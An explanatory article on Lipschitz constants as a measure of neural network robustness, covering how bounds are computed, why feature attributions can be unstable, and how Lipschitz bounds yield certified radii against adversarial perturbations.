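# Lipschitz continuity as a measure of neural network robustness, and whether it makes feature attributions reliable

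## What is a Lipschitz constant, and what is a feature attribution?

A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another. An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns a score for each class, such as "cat" or "lorry". The function's Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. Researchers use it to measure, and sometimes to prove, a network's robustness to small changes in its input. A feature attribution is a set of scores for a single prediction, one for each input feature (such as a pixel), meant to show how much that feature contributed.

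Limiting how fast a network's output can change can partly limit how fast an explanation of that output changes, and may lead people to trust the explanation more. How much it helps depends on the attribution method and on what "trust" means, so "Lipschitz constant" and "feature attribution" need exact definitions first.

### The Lipschitz condition

The condition carries the name of Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), who spent most of his career as a professor of mathematics at Bonn. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace an early form of it to his 1864 work on Fourier series. A function $f$ satisfies it if there is a number $L$ such that

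$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } x'.$$

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers. The smallest $L$ that works is the Lipschitz constant. If it is 3, then moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3, wherever the input started.

This constant is global because it has to hold for all pairs of inputs. A local Lipschitz constant has to hold only within a given neighbourhood of one input. The function $x^2$ has no global constant, because it gets steeper without limit, but between $x=1$ and $x=3$ its slope never exceeds 6, so its local constant there is 6. A network's global constant covers every possible input, including static that nobody would feed to the network, so the local constant near a real photograph may be far smaller.

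The constant also depends on the norm. The usual family is the $p$-norms, $\|z\|_p = (\sum_i |z_i|^p)^{1/p}$. With $p=2$ this is ordinary Euclidean length, with $p=1$ it is the sum of the absolute values, and the limiting case $p=\infty$ is the largest absolute value. Take $f(x_1,x_2)=3x_1+4x_2$ and let the input move by a distance of 1:

- In the $\infty$-norm both coordinates may rise by 1, and the output rises by 7.
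- In the 2-norm the best move is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the output rises by 5.
- In the 1-norm the best move puts everything on $x_2$, and the output rises by 4.

So the same function has the constants 7, 5 and 4, and a Lipschitz constant means very little unless its norms are stated. The norms differ much more when there are many inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing each number by 1/255 is a change of about 0.004 in the $\infty$-norm and about 1.5 in the 2-norm.

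The three answers above are themselves norms of the gradient, the list of slopes $(3,4)$: the sum is 7, the Euclidean length 5, the maximum 4. This holds generally. If a $p$-norm measures the input, the matching "dual" norm for the gradient is the $q$-norm with $1/p+1/q=1$, and for a differentiable function with a single output (on a domain without gaps or dents)

$$L=\sup_x \|\nabla f(x)\|_q .$$

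*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the Euclidean case, where the smallest valid $L$ is the largest gradient size. Along a straight line from $x$ to $x'$, each small step changes the output by at most the local gradient size times the length of the step, so the total change is at most the largest gradient size times the distance. No smaller $L$ works, because a short enough step in the steepest direction, taken where the gradient is largest, comes arbitrarily close to that limit.

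A Lipschitz function can have kinks, where no gradient exists. The absolute value $|x|$ has Lipschitz constant 1 and a kink at zero. So does the ReLU, $\max(0,x)$, a very common building block of neural networks that keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. By Rademacher's theorem, the kinks of a Lipschitz function take up no volume, so a randomly chosen point almost surely has a gradient. At the kinks, mathematicians use a generalised gradient, which for the ReLU at zero is the set of all slopes from 0 to 1. The Lipschitz condition does not limit how abruptly the gradient changes. For example, the ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero.

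### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier picks the class with the highest score. That choice can't be Lipschitz, because it jumps when the input crosses the border between two classes. As Brau and colleagues point out, "Lipschitz classifier" is therefore shorthand for a classifier whose scores are Lipschitz.

The Lipschitz constant became a practical concern when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign a particular wrong class. They found such a change for every network and image they tried, and it was hard to see with the naked eye. They called the altered images adversarial examples. In one set, AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, classified altered pictures of various things as "ostrich".

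An experiment with handwritten digits shows why a worst-case measure is the right one. With pixel values between 0 and 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes of about 0.06, chosen to make the classifier fail, reduced its accuracy to zero. The direction of a change can matter far more than its size, so a Lipschitz constant has to bound the effect of changes in every direction, including the worst.

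Szegedy and colleagues also computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each main layer of AlexNet. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, but they multiply from layer to layer, and their product is about 793,000 (leaving out the normalisation layers). With a bound that large, an invisible change to the input could alter the output almost arbitrarily. They stressed that a large bound doesn't prove adversarial examples exist, whereas a small enough bound rules them out. A small bound also lets us compute a certified radius, a distance from an input within which the predicted class provably stays the same.

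### Attributions from gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list $(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $x_i$ to the prediction, relative to a baseline $x'$. The baseline is an input, such as a black image, that represents the absence of features. One use the paper describes is helping a doctor see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis.

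A simple function for comparing attribution methods is $f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1,x_2)$. At the input $(1,3)$, with baseline $(0,0)$, its output is 1. The function is a small ReLU network, because $\min(x_1,x_2)=x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, and its Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm is 1.

The oldest of the gradient-based attributions for deep image classifiers is the saliency map of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. In a linear model the size of a pixel's weight tells how much the pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score $S_c$. The saliency of pixel $i$ is therefore

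$$\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_i}\right| \text{ at } I_0,$$

with the largest value over the three colour channels if the image is in colour. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map. In the toy example the minimum follows $x_1$ alone, so the saliencies are $(1,0)$.

Saliency has a well-known weakness. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, and so is the saliency, although the output owes its whole value to $x$. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

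$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

For the flat function this gives 1, as it should. In general the scores add up exactly to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral. The result depends on the baseline. For the minimum at $(1,3)$, the baseline $(0,0)$ gives $(1,0)$, while the baseline $(1,0)$, where the output is also zero, gives all the credit to the other feature, with scores $(0,1)$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show the same effect with a product of two inputs, and argue that neither answer is an error, since each compares the input with a different baseline.

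### Attributions from removing features

Removal-based attributions require only the model's outputs on altered inputs, not its derivatives, so they also work when the model's internals are inaccessible.

Occlusion is the simplest attribution method. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered parts of an image and observed how the classifier's output changed. The score of a patch is $f(x)-f(x_{\text{patch covered}})$. In the toy example, setting either feature to zero takes the output from 1 to 0, so each feature gets a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the output being explained.

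Shapley values avoid this double counting. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and $d$ the number of features. Then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. In words: add the features one at a time in random order, note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average over all orders. For the minimum, whichever feature arrives last produces the entire change, so each gets one half.

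A network usually can't run with features missing, so we have to choose how to define $v$. In SHAP, the version Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$. That expectation is hard to compute, so people commonly assume the features are independent and fill in the missing ones with values from the data. The number of subsets in the sum also doubles with each added feature, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

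*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. For an image, it works roughly as follows: LIME divides the image into patches, paints over random subsets of them in the average colour of their surroundings, and runs the network on each altered copy. It then fits a linear function to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original and usually penalising complexity. The function's coefficients are the attributions. Lundberg and Lee showed that with one particular choice of weights and no complexity penalty, this regression computes Shapley values. LIME's own weights were chosen by rule of thumb and don't produce Shapley values.

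RISE, from the paper *RISE* (2018) by Petsiuk and colleagues, also uses random masks but skips the regression. With $M$ a random mask and $f(x\odot M)$ the output for the masked image, the score of pixel $i$ is

$$a_i=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M_i]}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x\odot M)\,M_i\big].$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that if every pixel is either fully on or fully off, this is the average output over the masks that keep pixel $i$. Actual RISE masks start as coarse grids and have soft edges after enlargement.

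| Method | Group | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | gradient-based | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | gradient-based | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | removal-based | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | removal-based | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| LIME (equal weights, no penalty) | removal-based | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| RISE (each feature kept half the time) | removal-based | 1/2 | 1/2 |

These are the scores for $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, where an input of zero means the feature is absent. Attribution methods also disagree on real models. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

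### What "reliable" can mean

With no agreed correct answer to compare against, people who call an attribution reliable may have quite different things in mind.

Stability means that nearby inputs receive similar attributions. It is a property of the map from inputs to attributions, and one can measure it without knowing whether the attributions are good. For example, a method that returned the same attributions for every input would be perfectly stable.

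An attribution is faithful if it correctly shows what the model's output depends on. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a map that highlights the boat will look sensible to most viewers but be unfaithful. The obvious test is to remove the features with the highest scores and see whether the output drops, but the altered image may resemble nothing in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues found no experimental test that could separate a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or from the effects of altering the image, so they argued from axioms instead.

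An attribution method resists manipulation if nobody can change the attribution at will while keeping the prediction the same. A small input change that does this is called an attribution attack. As with the digit classifier, tolerance of random noise is little evidence of resistance to deliberate changes. A worst-case bound on how much the attribution can change across all nearby inputs would rule out attacks through the input, but somebody who controls the model could still manipulate the attribution without changing the input.

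### The Lipschitz constant of an explanation

An attribution method turns an input into a list of numbers, so it is also a function and may have its own Lipschitz constant, which can differ from the model's. The function $1000x$ has the constant 1000, but its saliency is 1000 everywhere, so its saliency map has the constant 0. The function $\min(x, y)$ has the constant 1, but its saliencies change from $(1,0)$ at $(2.99, 3)$ to $(0,1)$ at $(3.01, 3)$. These inputs are 0.02 apart and their saliencies are about 1.41 apart, a ratio of about 71. The ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach each other from opposite sides of the kink at $x = y$, so the saliency map has no finite Lipschitz constant.

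Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed this second kind of constant as a measure of how robust an explanation is. For an attribution method $\phi$ and an input $x$ it is

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}.$$

They made the measure local because nobody expects two very different inputs to have similar explanations. For most methods, they couldn't feasibly compute the maximum exactly, so they searched for it with a limited number of trials, 200 for most methods and 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP. The true maximum may be higher than the highest value they found. Tiny steps make no sense when features are categories, as in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, so there they compared pairs of real cases from the test set.

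Most of the methods did badly. In one example, a standard image network labelled a photograph "bull mastiff" with probability 0.7308. After a change mostly invisible to a human viewer, the probability was 0.7307, but the saliency map was strikingly different. Methods that query the model on altered inputs, especially LIME, tended to be less stable than gradient-based ones. The shorter search can't explain this, because fewer trials make a method look more stable. Random sampling might explain part of it, because two runs of LIME on the same input can differ, and dividing that difference by a very small distance gives a large ratio.

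Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say the measure has no ideal value, and they use it only to compare methods. Even comparisons need care, because multiplying all of a method's scores by ten multiplies its $\hat L$ by ten without changing the explanation. They also raise a harder problem, which arises when a network depends on background noise that differs from image to image. Someone debugging the network needs a map that includes the noisy pixels, even if the map then varies greatly between similar images. But a map without those pixels is better for someone who wants to learn about the subject of the images, and who may want the explanation to be steadier than the model.

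## How is a network's Lipschitz constant measured, and what does its size say about robustness?

The figure of about 793,000 that Szegedy and colleagues obtained for AlexNet is an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, which may be much smaller. There is no simple way to calculate the exact constant from the weights. Researchers therefore compute upper bounds from the weights and find lower bounds by searching for inputs where the network's output changes rapidly.

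### Multiplying the layers

In a simple network, each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. If the first layer has Lipschitz constant $L_1$ and the second has $L_2$, an input change of size 1 becomes a change of at most $L_1$ after the first layer and at most $L_1L_2$ after the second.

A linear layer computes $Wx+b$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights. The shift $b$ is the same for every input, so it cancels when we compare two outputs. What remains is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. In the 2-norm this is the largest singular value of $W$, also called its spectral norm $\|W\|_2$. Since the ReLU has the constant 1, a ReLU network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_K$ satisfies

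$$L\le \|W_1\|_2\,\|W_2\|_2\cdots\|W_K\|_2 .$$

The usual way to find a spectral norm is the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by $W$ and its transpose until the vector points in the direction that $W$ stretches most. Brau and colleagues warn that this method approaches the answer from below. Stopping early gives an estimate that is slightly too small, so an upper bound computed from it may be too low to be valid.

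The product grows quickly with depth. Many image networks consist of residual blocks, which add their input to the output of their inner layers. The constant of a block is therefore at most 1 plus the constant of its inner layers. If the inner layers of each block have constant 1, the bound for a chain of 16 blocks is $2^{16}=65{,}536$.

Here is a small network for which the product is too large:

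$$f(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x),\qquad W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both spectral norms are 2, so their product is 4. But the network simplifies to $f(x)=(2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\,2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$, whose Lipschitz constant is 2, because the first layer doubles only $x_1$ and the second doubles only $x_2$.

The ReLU can cause a similar error. The absolute value function can be written as a two-layer network, $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Its weight matrices are the column $(1,-1)$ and the row $(1,1)$, each with spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of the norms is 2, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The product would be right if both neurons could respond to the same small change, but they are never active at the same time.

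Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, combine the two causes. The product is exact only if, at some input, the active neurons carry the direction that each layer has stretched most onto the direction that the next layer stretches most. If these directions were random and each layer stretched one direction much more than the rest, each ReLU layer would make the product too large by a further factor of about $\pi$, so with five linear layers and four ReLU layers between them, it would be about 100 times too large. Their method, SeqLip, accounts for this misalignment by searching, for each pair of neighbouring layers, for the pattern of active neurons that gives the greatest stretch, and then multiplying the results.

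They tested both bounds on small trained networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer. With only two inputs, a fine grid of test points gives nearly the true constant.

| Layers | Product of spectral norms | SeqLip | Grid search (close to the truth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The true constant hardly grows with depth until the last row, where the product is more than 1,100 times too large. For AlexNet, with different weights from those of Szegedy and colleagues, the product was about 36 million and SeqLip gave about 5.5 million.

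### Why nobody computes it exactly

A ReLU network is linear wherever the pattern of active and inactive neurons stays the same. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore the most that any of these linear maps stretches a distance, taken over all patterns that occur. This is hard to compute because each added neuron can double the number of patterns, so 20 neurons can have up to about a million.

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even for ReLU networks with two layers. This means that an algorithm that always computed it in a reasonable (polynomial) time could also be used to solve a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. The proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-hard, maximising a certain quadratic function over a cube. It then constructs a network in which the on-off states of the neurons correspond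 to the corners of the cube, so the maximum can be worked out from the network's constant. According to Luo and colleagues, Jordan and Dimakis showed in 2020 that even approximating the constant is intractable, under a somewhat stronger assumption.

This result concerns the worst case, and computing the constant can still be feasible for small networks. Jordan and Dimakis wrote a program, LipMIP, that finds the exact constant of a ReLU network over a bounded region, in the 1-norm and the $\infty$-norm, but it takes a lot of computation.

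### Tighter bounds

The best-known compromise is LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. LipSDP ignores the ReLU's exact shape and uses only the fact that its slope always lies between 0 and 1.

The absolute value shows how this works. Let the input change by $\Delta$, and let $p$ and $q$ be the resulting changes in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Because of the slope limits, $p$ lies between 0 and $\Delta$, so $p(\Delta-p)\ge 0$. In the same way $q(-\Delta-q)\ge 0$. Now,

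$$\Delta^2-(p+q)^2=(\Delta-p+q)^2+2\,p(\Delta-p)+2\,q(-\Delta-q),$$

as one can check by multiplying out. Nothing on the right can be negative. So the output change $p+q$ is never larger than $\Delta$, and the constant is at most 1, which is exactly right. The product of spectral norms gave 2.

The proof depends on choosing the right multipliers, here the two 2s. For a larger network, LipSDP searches for the multipliers, one per neuron, that give the smallest provable $L$. This search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve without getting stuck at a suboptimal answer.

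LipSDP's computing time rises steeply with network size. With one hidden layer of 500 neurons, the calculation took Fazlyab and colleagues about 5 seconds on an ordinary processor. With 3,000 neurons it took 12 minutes, about 140 times as long. A faster variant with only one multiplier per layer took 8 minutes but gives a looser bound. For a network of 500 layers with 100 neurons each, they split the network into pieces of five layers and multiplied the pieces' bounds, which reintroduces some of the looseness they wanted to avoid. On networks that classify handwritten digits, LipSDP's bounds were clearly tighter than SeqLip's. They also noted that SeqLip's search is greedy and may return a number below the true constant.

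*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) makes LipSDP faster by splitting its one large constraint into many small ones that are together equivalent, so the bound gets no worse. However, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods of this family as still much less scalable than multiplying norms.

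The local constant is often easier to bound. Fast-Lip, another method that Luo and colleagues review, first identifies the neurons that cannot switch on or off within a given distance of the input, so only the remaining neurons are uncertain. For $|x|$ at $x=3$, a move of up to 1 leaves the first neuron on and the second off, so the function is $x$ there and the bound is exact.

In a 2026 review, Luo and colleagues still find a trade-off between speed, tightness and scale. Brau and colleagues add that a better estimate doesn't by itself make a network robust, because an ordinary network's Lipschitz constant may be large even when calculated exactly. They prefer to build networks with a known constant from the start.

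### Lower bounds from sampled gradients

The slope at any input is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because the constant is at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere. For a network with many outputs, this slope is the spectral norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, used the largest value of this norm at training examples as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant and the product of the layers' constants as an upper bound. In a small example with two inputs, the lower bound was 135.8 and the upper bound was 389.1. The largest slope at a million points across the whole input region was 144.2, only about 6% above the lower bound.

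The gap was far larger for ResNet50, a common 50-layer image classifier, on 200,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection. The upper and lower bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. Even before training, the upper bound was around $10^{27}$, which is valid but too large to be useful.

To check whether the lower bound is close to the true value, Khromov and Singh tried to raise it. For the smaller ResNet18, they took the 1,000 images with the largest slopes, blended them with one another, and measured the slopes at a million of these blends. The slopes were larger, but by less than a factor of two. This is decent evidence that the network is not vastly steeper among inputs that resemble photographs. It is much weaker evidence about the global constant, which covers all inputs, and it can't rule out a narrow, much steeper region that the samples missed. Khromov and Singh also estimate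 that measuring the slopes across all of ImageNet once would take almost as much compute as training the network.

### The CLEVER score

To prove robustness one needs an upper bound, because a single steep place may be enough for an attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), by Weng, Zhang and colleagues, tried to get the best of both with a score called CLEVER, which estimates the largest slope near an input from a sample of slopes. It works like this:

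1. Take the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class, and call this difference $g$.
2. Pick random points within a distance $R$ of the input $x_0$ and compute the size of the gradient of $g$ at each. Do this in batches, and keep the largest value from each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these batch maxima. Such a distribution has a highest possible value, and this value serves as the estimate $\hat L$ of the local Lipschitz constant of $g$.
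4. The score is $g(x_0)/\hat L$, or $R$ if that is smaller.

The score estimates a distance within which no change to the input can make the rival class win. Step 3 relies on a theorem from extreme value theory that limits the maximum of a large sample to a few types of distribution.

Goodfellow objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and gave a counterexample in which the inputs to any fragile network are first rounded to 255 levels. This barely changes the network's predictions, since ordinary digital images are stored with about that precision. But the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient at random points is almost surely zero, and CLEVER would rate the network as extremely robust. CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions, and a function with jumps isn't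 Lipschitz, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with very steep ramps. The function is then Lipschitz, and the narrower the ramps are, the smaller the chance that a sample lands on one.

This is an example of gradient masking, where a model has adversarial examples but its gradients are useless for finding them. Gradient masking was common at the time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of the defences presented at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, relied on it.

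Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they intended CLEVER for a network's designers, who know whether it contains a rounding step. Because rounding barely changes the input, the designers can compute the gradient as if the rounding step left its input unchanged. Weng, Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 121-layer image classifier, using the second-ranked class as the rival. The average score fell from 0.142 for the plain network to 0.102 with coarse rounding and 0.115 with JPEG compression, whereas masking should have raised it.

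The reply solves the staircase problem only for users who know the staircase is there. Goodfellow had already granted that users who are aware of the problem may be able to work around it, and was worried about those who aren't. Rounding errors inside a computer can also wipe out gradients, and a user who gets a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed. Luo and colleagues summarize the current view that CLEVER scales well and often gives tight estimates, but provides no formal certificate.

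### Attention has no global constant

So far the constant has been hard to compute, but it has existed. For transformers, the networks behind today's language models, it usually doesn't. The reason is dot-product self-attention. Its input is a sequence of $n$ tokens (words, pieces of words or patches of an image), each represented by a list of numbers. With the tokens as the rows of a matrix $x$, an attention layer computes

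$$\mathrm{Att}(x)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{xW_QW_K^{\top}x^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)xW_V ,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries per token (in this single-head version) and $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned weights. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. So the new version of each token is a weighted average of all tokens, after multiplication by $W_V$.

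In a linear layer the weights are fixed. Here the input also determines the weights of the average, and this makes the slope unlimited. Suppose each token is a single number, all the learned weights are 1, and the sequence is $(0,\,t,\,-t)$. The first token's scores are all zero, so it gives every token the weight 1/3, and its output is 0. Now raise the first token from 0 to a tiny $\varepsilon$. Its scores become $\varepsilon^2$, $\varepsilon t$ and $-\varepsilon t$, so some weight shifts from $-t$ to $t$, and to first order the output becomes

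$$\frac{1+2t^2}{3}\,\varepsilon .$$

The slope is 1 for $t=1$, 67 for $t=10$ and about 6,667 for $t=100$. It has no upper limit, so no finite $L$ works for all inputs. Kim and colleagues proved the general result in 2021, and Brau and colleagues note that it holds in every $p$-norm.

If the size of the input is limited, the slope is limited too. Luo and colleagues list three such bounds. The bound from Hu and colleagues (2024) grows with the square of the number of tokens, and Castin and colleagues (2024) improved this to the square root of that number. Both bounds also grow with the square of the input's size, as does the slope in the example. Yudin and colleagues (2025) added a factor that depends on how the attention is spread. This factor is close to zero if nearly all of each token's attention weight is on a single token, because a small change in the scores then hardly changes the weights.

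Another option is to change the layer. Kim and colleagues replaced the product of two tokens with the squared distance between them, which gives a finite constant, but the bound worsens as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer, which Brau and colleagues also describe, replaces every part of a transformer with a Lipschitz version, including the normalisation layers, whose slope otherwise grows without limit when the entries of a token are nearly equal. So far the benefit has mostly been steadier training. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design used in AlexNet and the ResNets.

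### What the size of the constant means

We can't judge a network's robustness from its Lipschitz constant alone, even if we know the constant exactly. If the constant is 50, multiplying all the network's scores by ten raises it to 500. But every score keeps its rank, so the network makes the same prediction for every input, and the same adversarial examples fool it. Dividing the scores by a million would give a tiny constant without making the network any more robust.

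The Lipschitz constant has to be judged relative to the margin, which is the winning class's score minus the runner-up's. Rescaling the network's scores multiplies both by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. Dividing the margin by the most it can fall per unit of distance gives a lower bound on how far an attacker has to move the input to change the predicted class. If the margin is 10 and can fall by at most 50 per unit, that distance is at least 0.2.

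A large margin alone does not guarantee robustness either. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same small photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average drop of almost 150 per unit. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34, yet a perturbation of 0.07 cannot change its prediction.

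The same caution applies when a network's constant changes during training. In one small network that Khromov and Singh trained, the lower bound on the constant grew by a factor of 63. Part of this growth may be just rescaling, because cross-entropy, the usual training objective, rewards larger scores even for examples the network already classifies correctly. Rescaling probably doesn't explain all of it, because they saw similar growth with squared error, which penalises scores that overshoot their targets.

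Comparisons of Lipschitz constants make more sense between networks that do the same task about equally well. Fazlyab and colleagues trained digit classifiers normally and with two methods meant to protect against adversarial examples. All were at least 95% accurate, and the networks trained with the protective methods had lower Lipschitz bounds. As they increased the protection required of a small network, its bound kept falling, but its accuracy eventually fell too. A network that gives every input the same scores has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and is perfectly robust, but it can't tell one class from another.

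Finally, a large global constant may come from a steep region among inputs that look like random static, which doesn't help an attacker who has to stay close to a real photograph. But steep regions can also be close to real data. In Khromov and Singh's example with two inputs, the network was steepest near the border between classes, close to the training examples. Scores have to change there for the network to tell the classes apart, and a small change to the input does the most harm there.

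## How does a Lipschitz bound prove that a prediction will not change?

A certified radius is the margin divided by the most the margin can fall per unit of distance. A known Lipschitz constant limits that rate, but the divisor depends on whether the constant applies to the whole list of scores or to each score separately.

### The certificate

Let $F(x)$ be the list of class scores for an input $x$, let $M$ be the margin, and let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of $F$, using the 2-norm for both inputs and scores. Let $\delta$ be a change to the input, and let the rival be any class other than the predicted one.

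1. By the Lipschitz condition, the list of scores moves by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$.
2. Let $a$ be the amount by which the winner's score falls and $b$ the amount by which the rival's score rises. Both are entries in the list of changes, so $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\le L\|\delta\|_2$.
3. The gap between the two classes shrinks by $a+b$. For a given $a^2+b^2$, this sum is largest when $a=b$, and then it equals $\sqrt2\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. So the gap shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|_2$.
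4. The gap was at least $M$ to begin with, so the rival can't catch up as long as $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|_2<M$.

The argument works for every rival, so the predicted class stays the same within the radius

$$r=\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives a similar proof. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) extends it to other $p$-norms, where $\sqrt2$ becomes $2^{1-1/p}$, which is 1 for the 1-norm and 2 for the $\infty$-norm.

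The factor of $\sqrt2$ depends on the Lipschitz bound applying to the whole vector of scores, so that the more the winner's score changes, the less the rival's can. If we only know that each individual score is $L$-Lipschitz, the winner's score may fall by $L\|\delta\|_2$ while the rival's rises by the same amount, so the divisor becomes $2L$.

For example, suppose a classifier has one input $x$ and two scores, $x$ and $-x$, each with the constant 1. At $x=1$ the margin is 2, and the classes tie at $x=0$, a distance of 1 away. Dividing the margin by $2L=2$ gives this distance exactly. The $\sqrt2$ formula with $L=1$ would give 1.41, which is too large, because that formula needs the constant for the pair of scores as a whole, which is $\sqrt2$. With that constant, it also gives 1.

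Since the radius in this example reaches the tie, no smaller divisor would be safe in general. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) makes the same point for every $p$-norm. The factor is easy to get wrong, even for specialists. For the $\infty$-norm, *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) gives the condition for a radius $\epsilon$ as $M>L\epsilon/2$. The correct condition is $M>2L\epsilon$, so the printed version makes the radius four times too large.

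For a particular network, we can often prove a larger radius by bounding the difference between two scores directly. Suppose the last layer is linear, with weights $w_A$ for the winner and $w_B$ for the rival, and the rest of the network has Lipschitz constant $L'$. Then the gap shrinks by at most $L'\|w_A-w_B\|_2$ per unit of distance. If $L'=1$, $w_A=(1,0)$ and $w_B=(0.8,0.6)$, this bound is 0.63. The general formula gives 1.90 for the same two-class network, so bounding the difference directly makes the radius three times as large. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this tighter bound in their experiments.

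Brau and colleagues compared two networks on the same photograph. The 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of 0.34, so its certified radius is $0.34/\sqrt2\approx0.24$. The photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing every number by 1/255 moves the photograph a distance of 0.22, which is within the radius, so no combination of increases and decreases of that size can change the prediction. The other network, a ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2, which would certify a radius of 7.2 if its Lipschitz constant were 1. But that margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the constant must be at least $10.2/(\sqrt2\times0.07)\approx103$.

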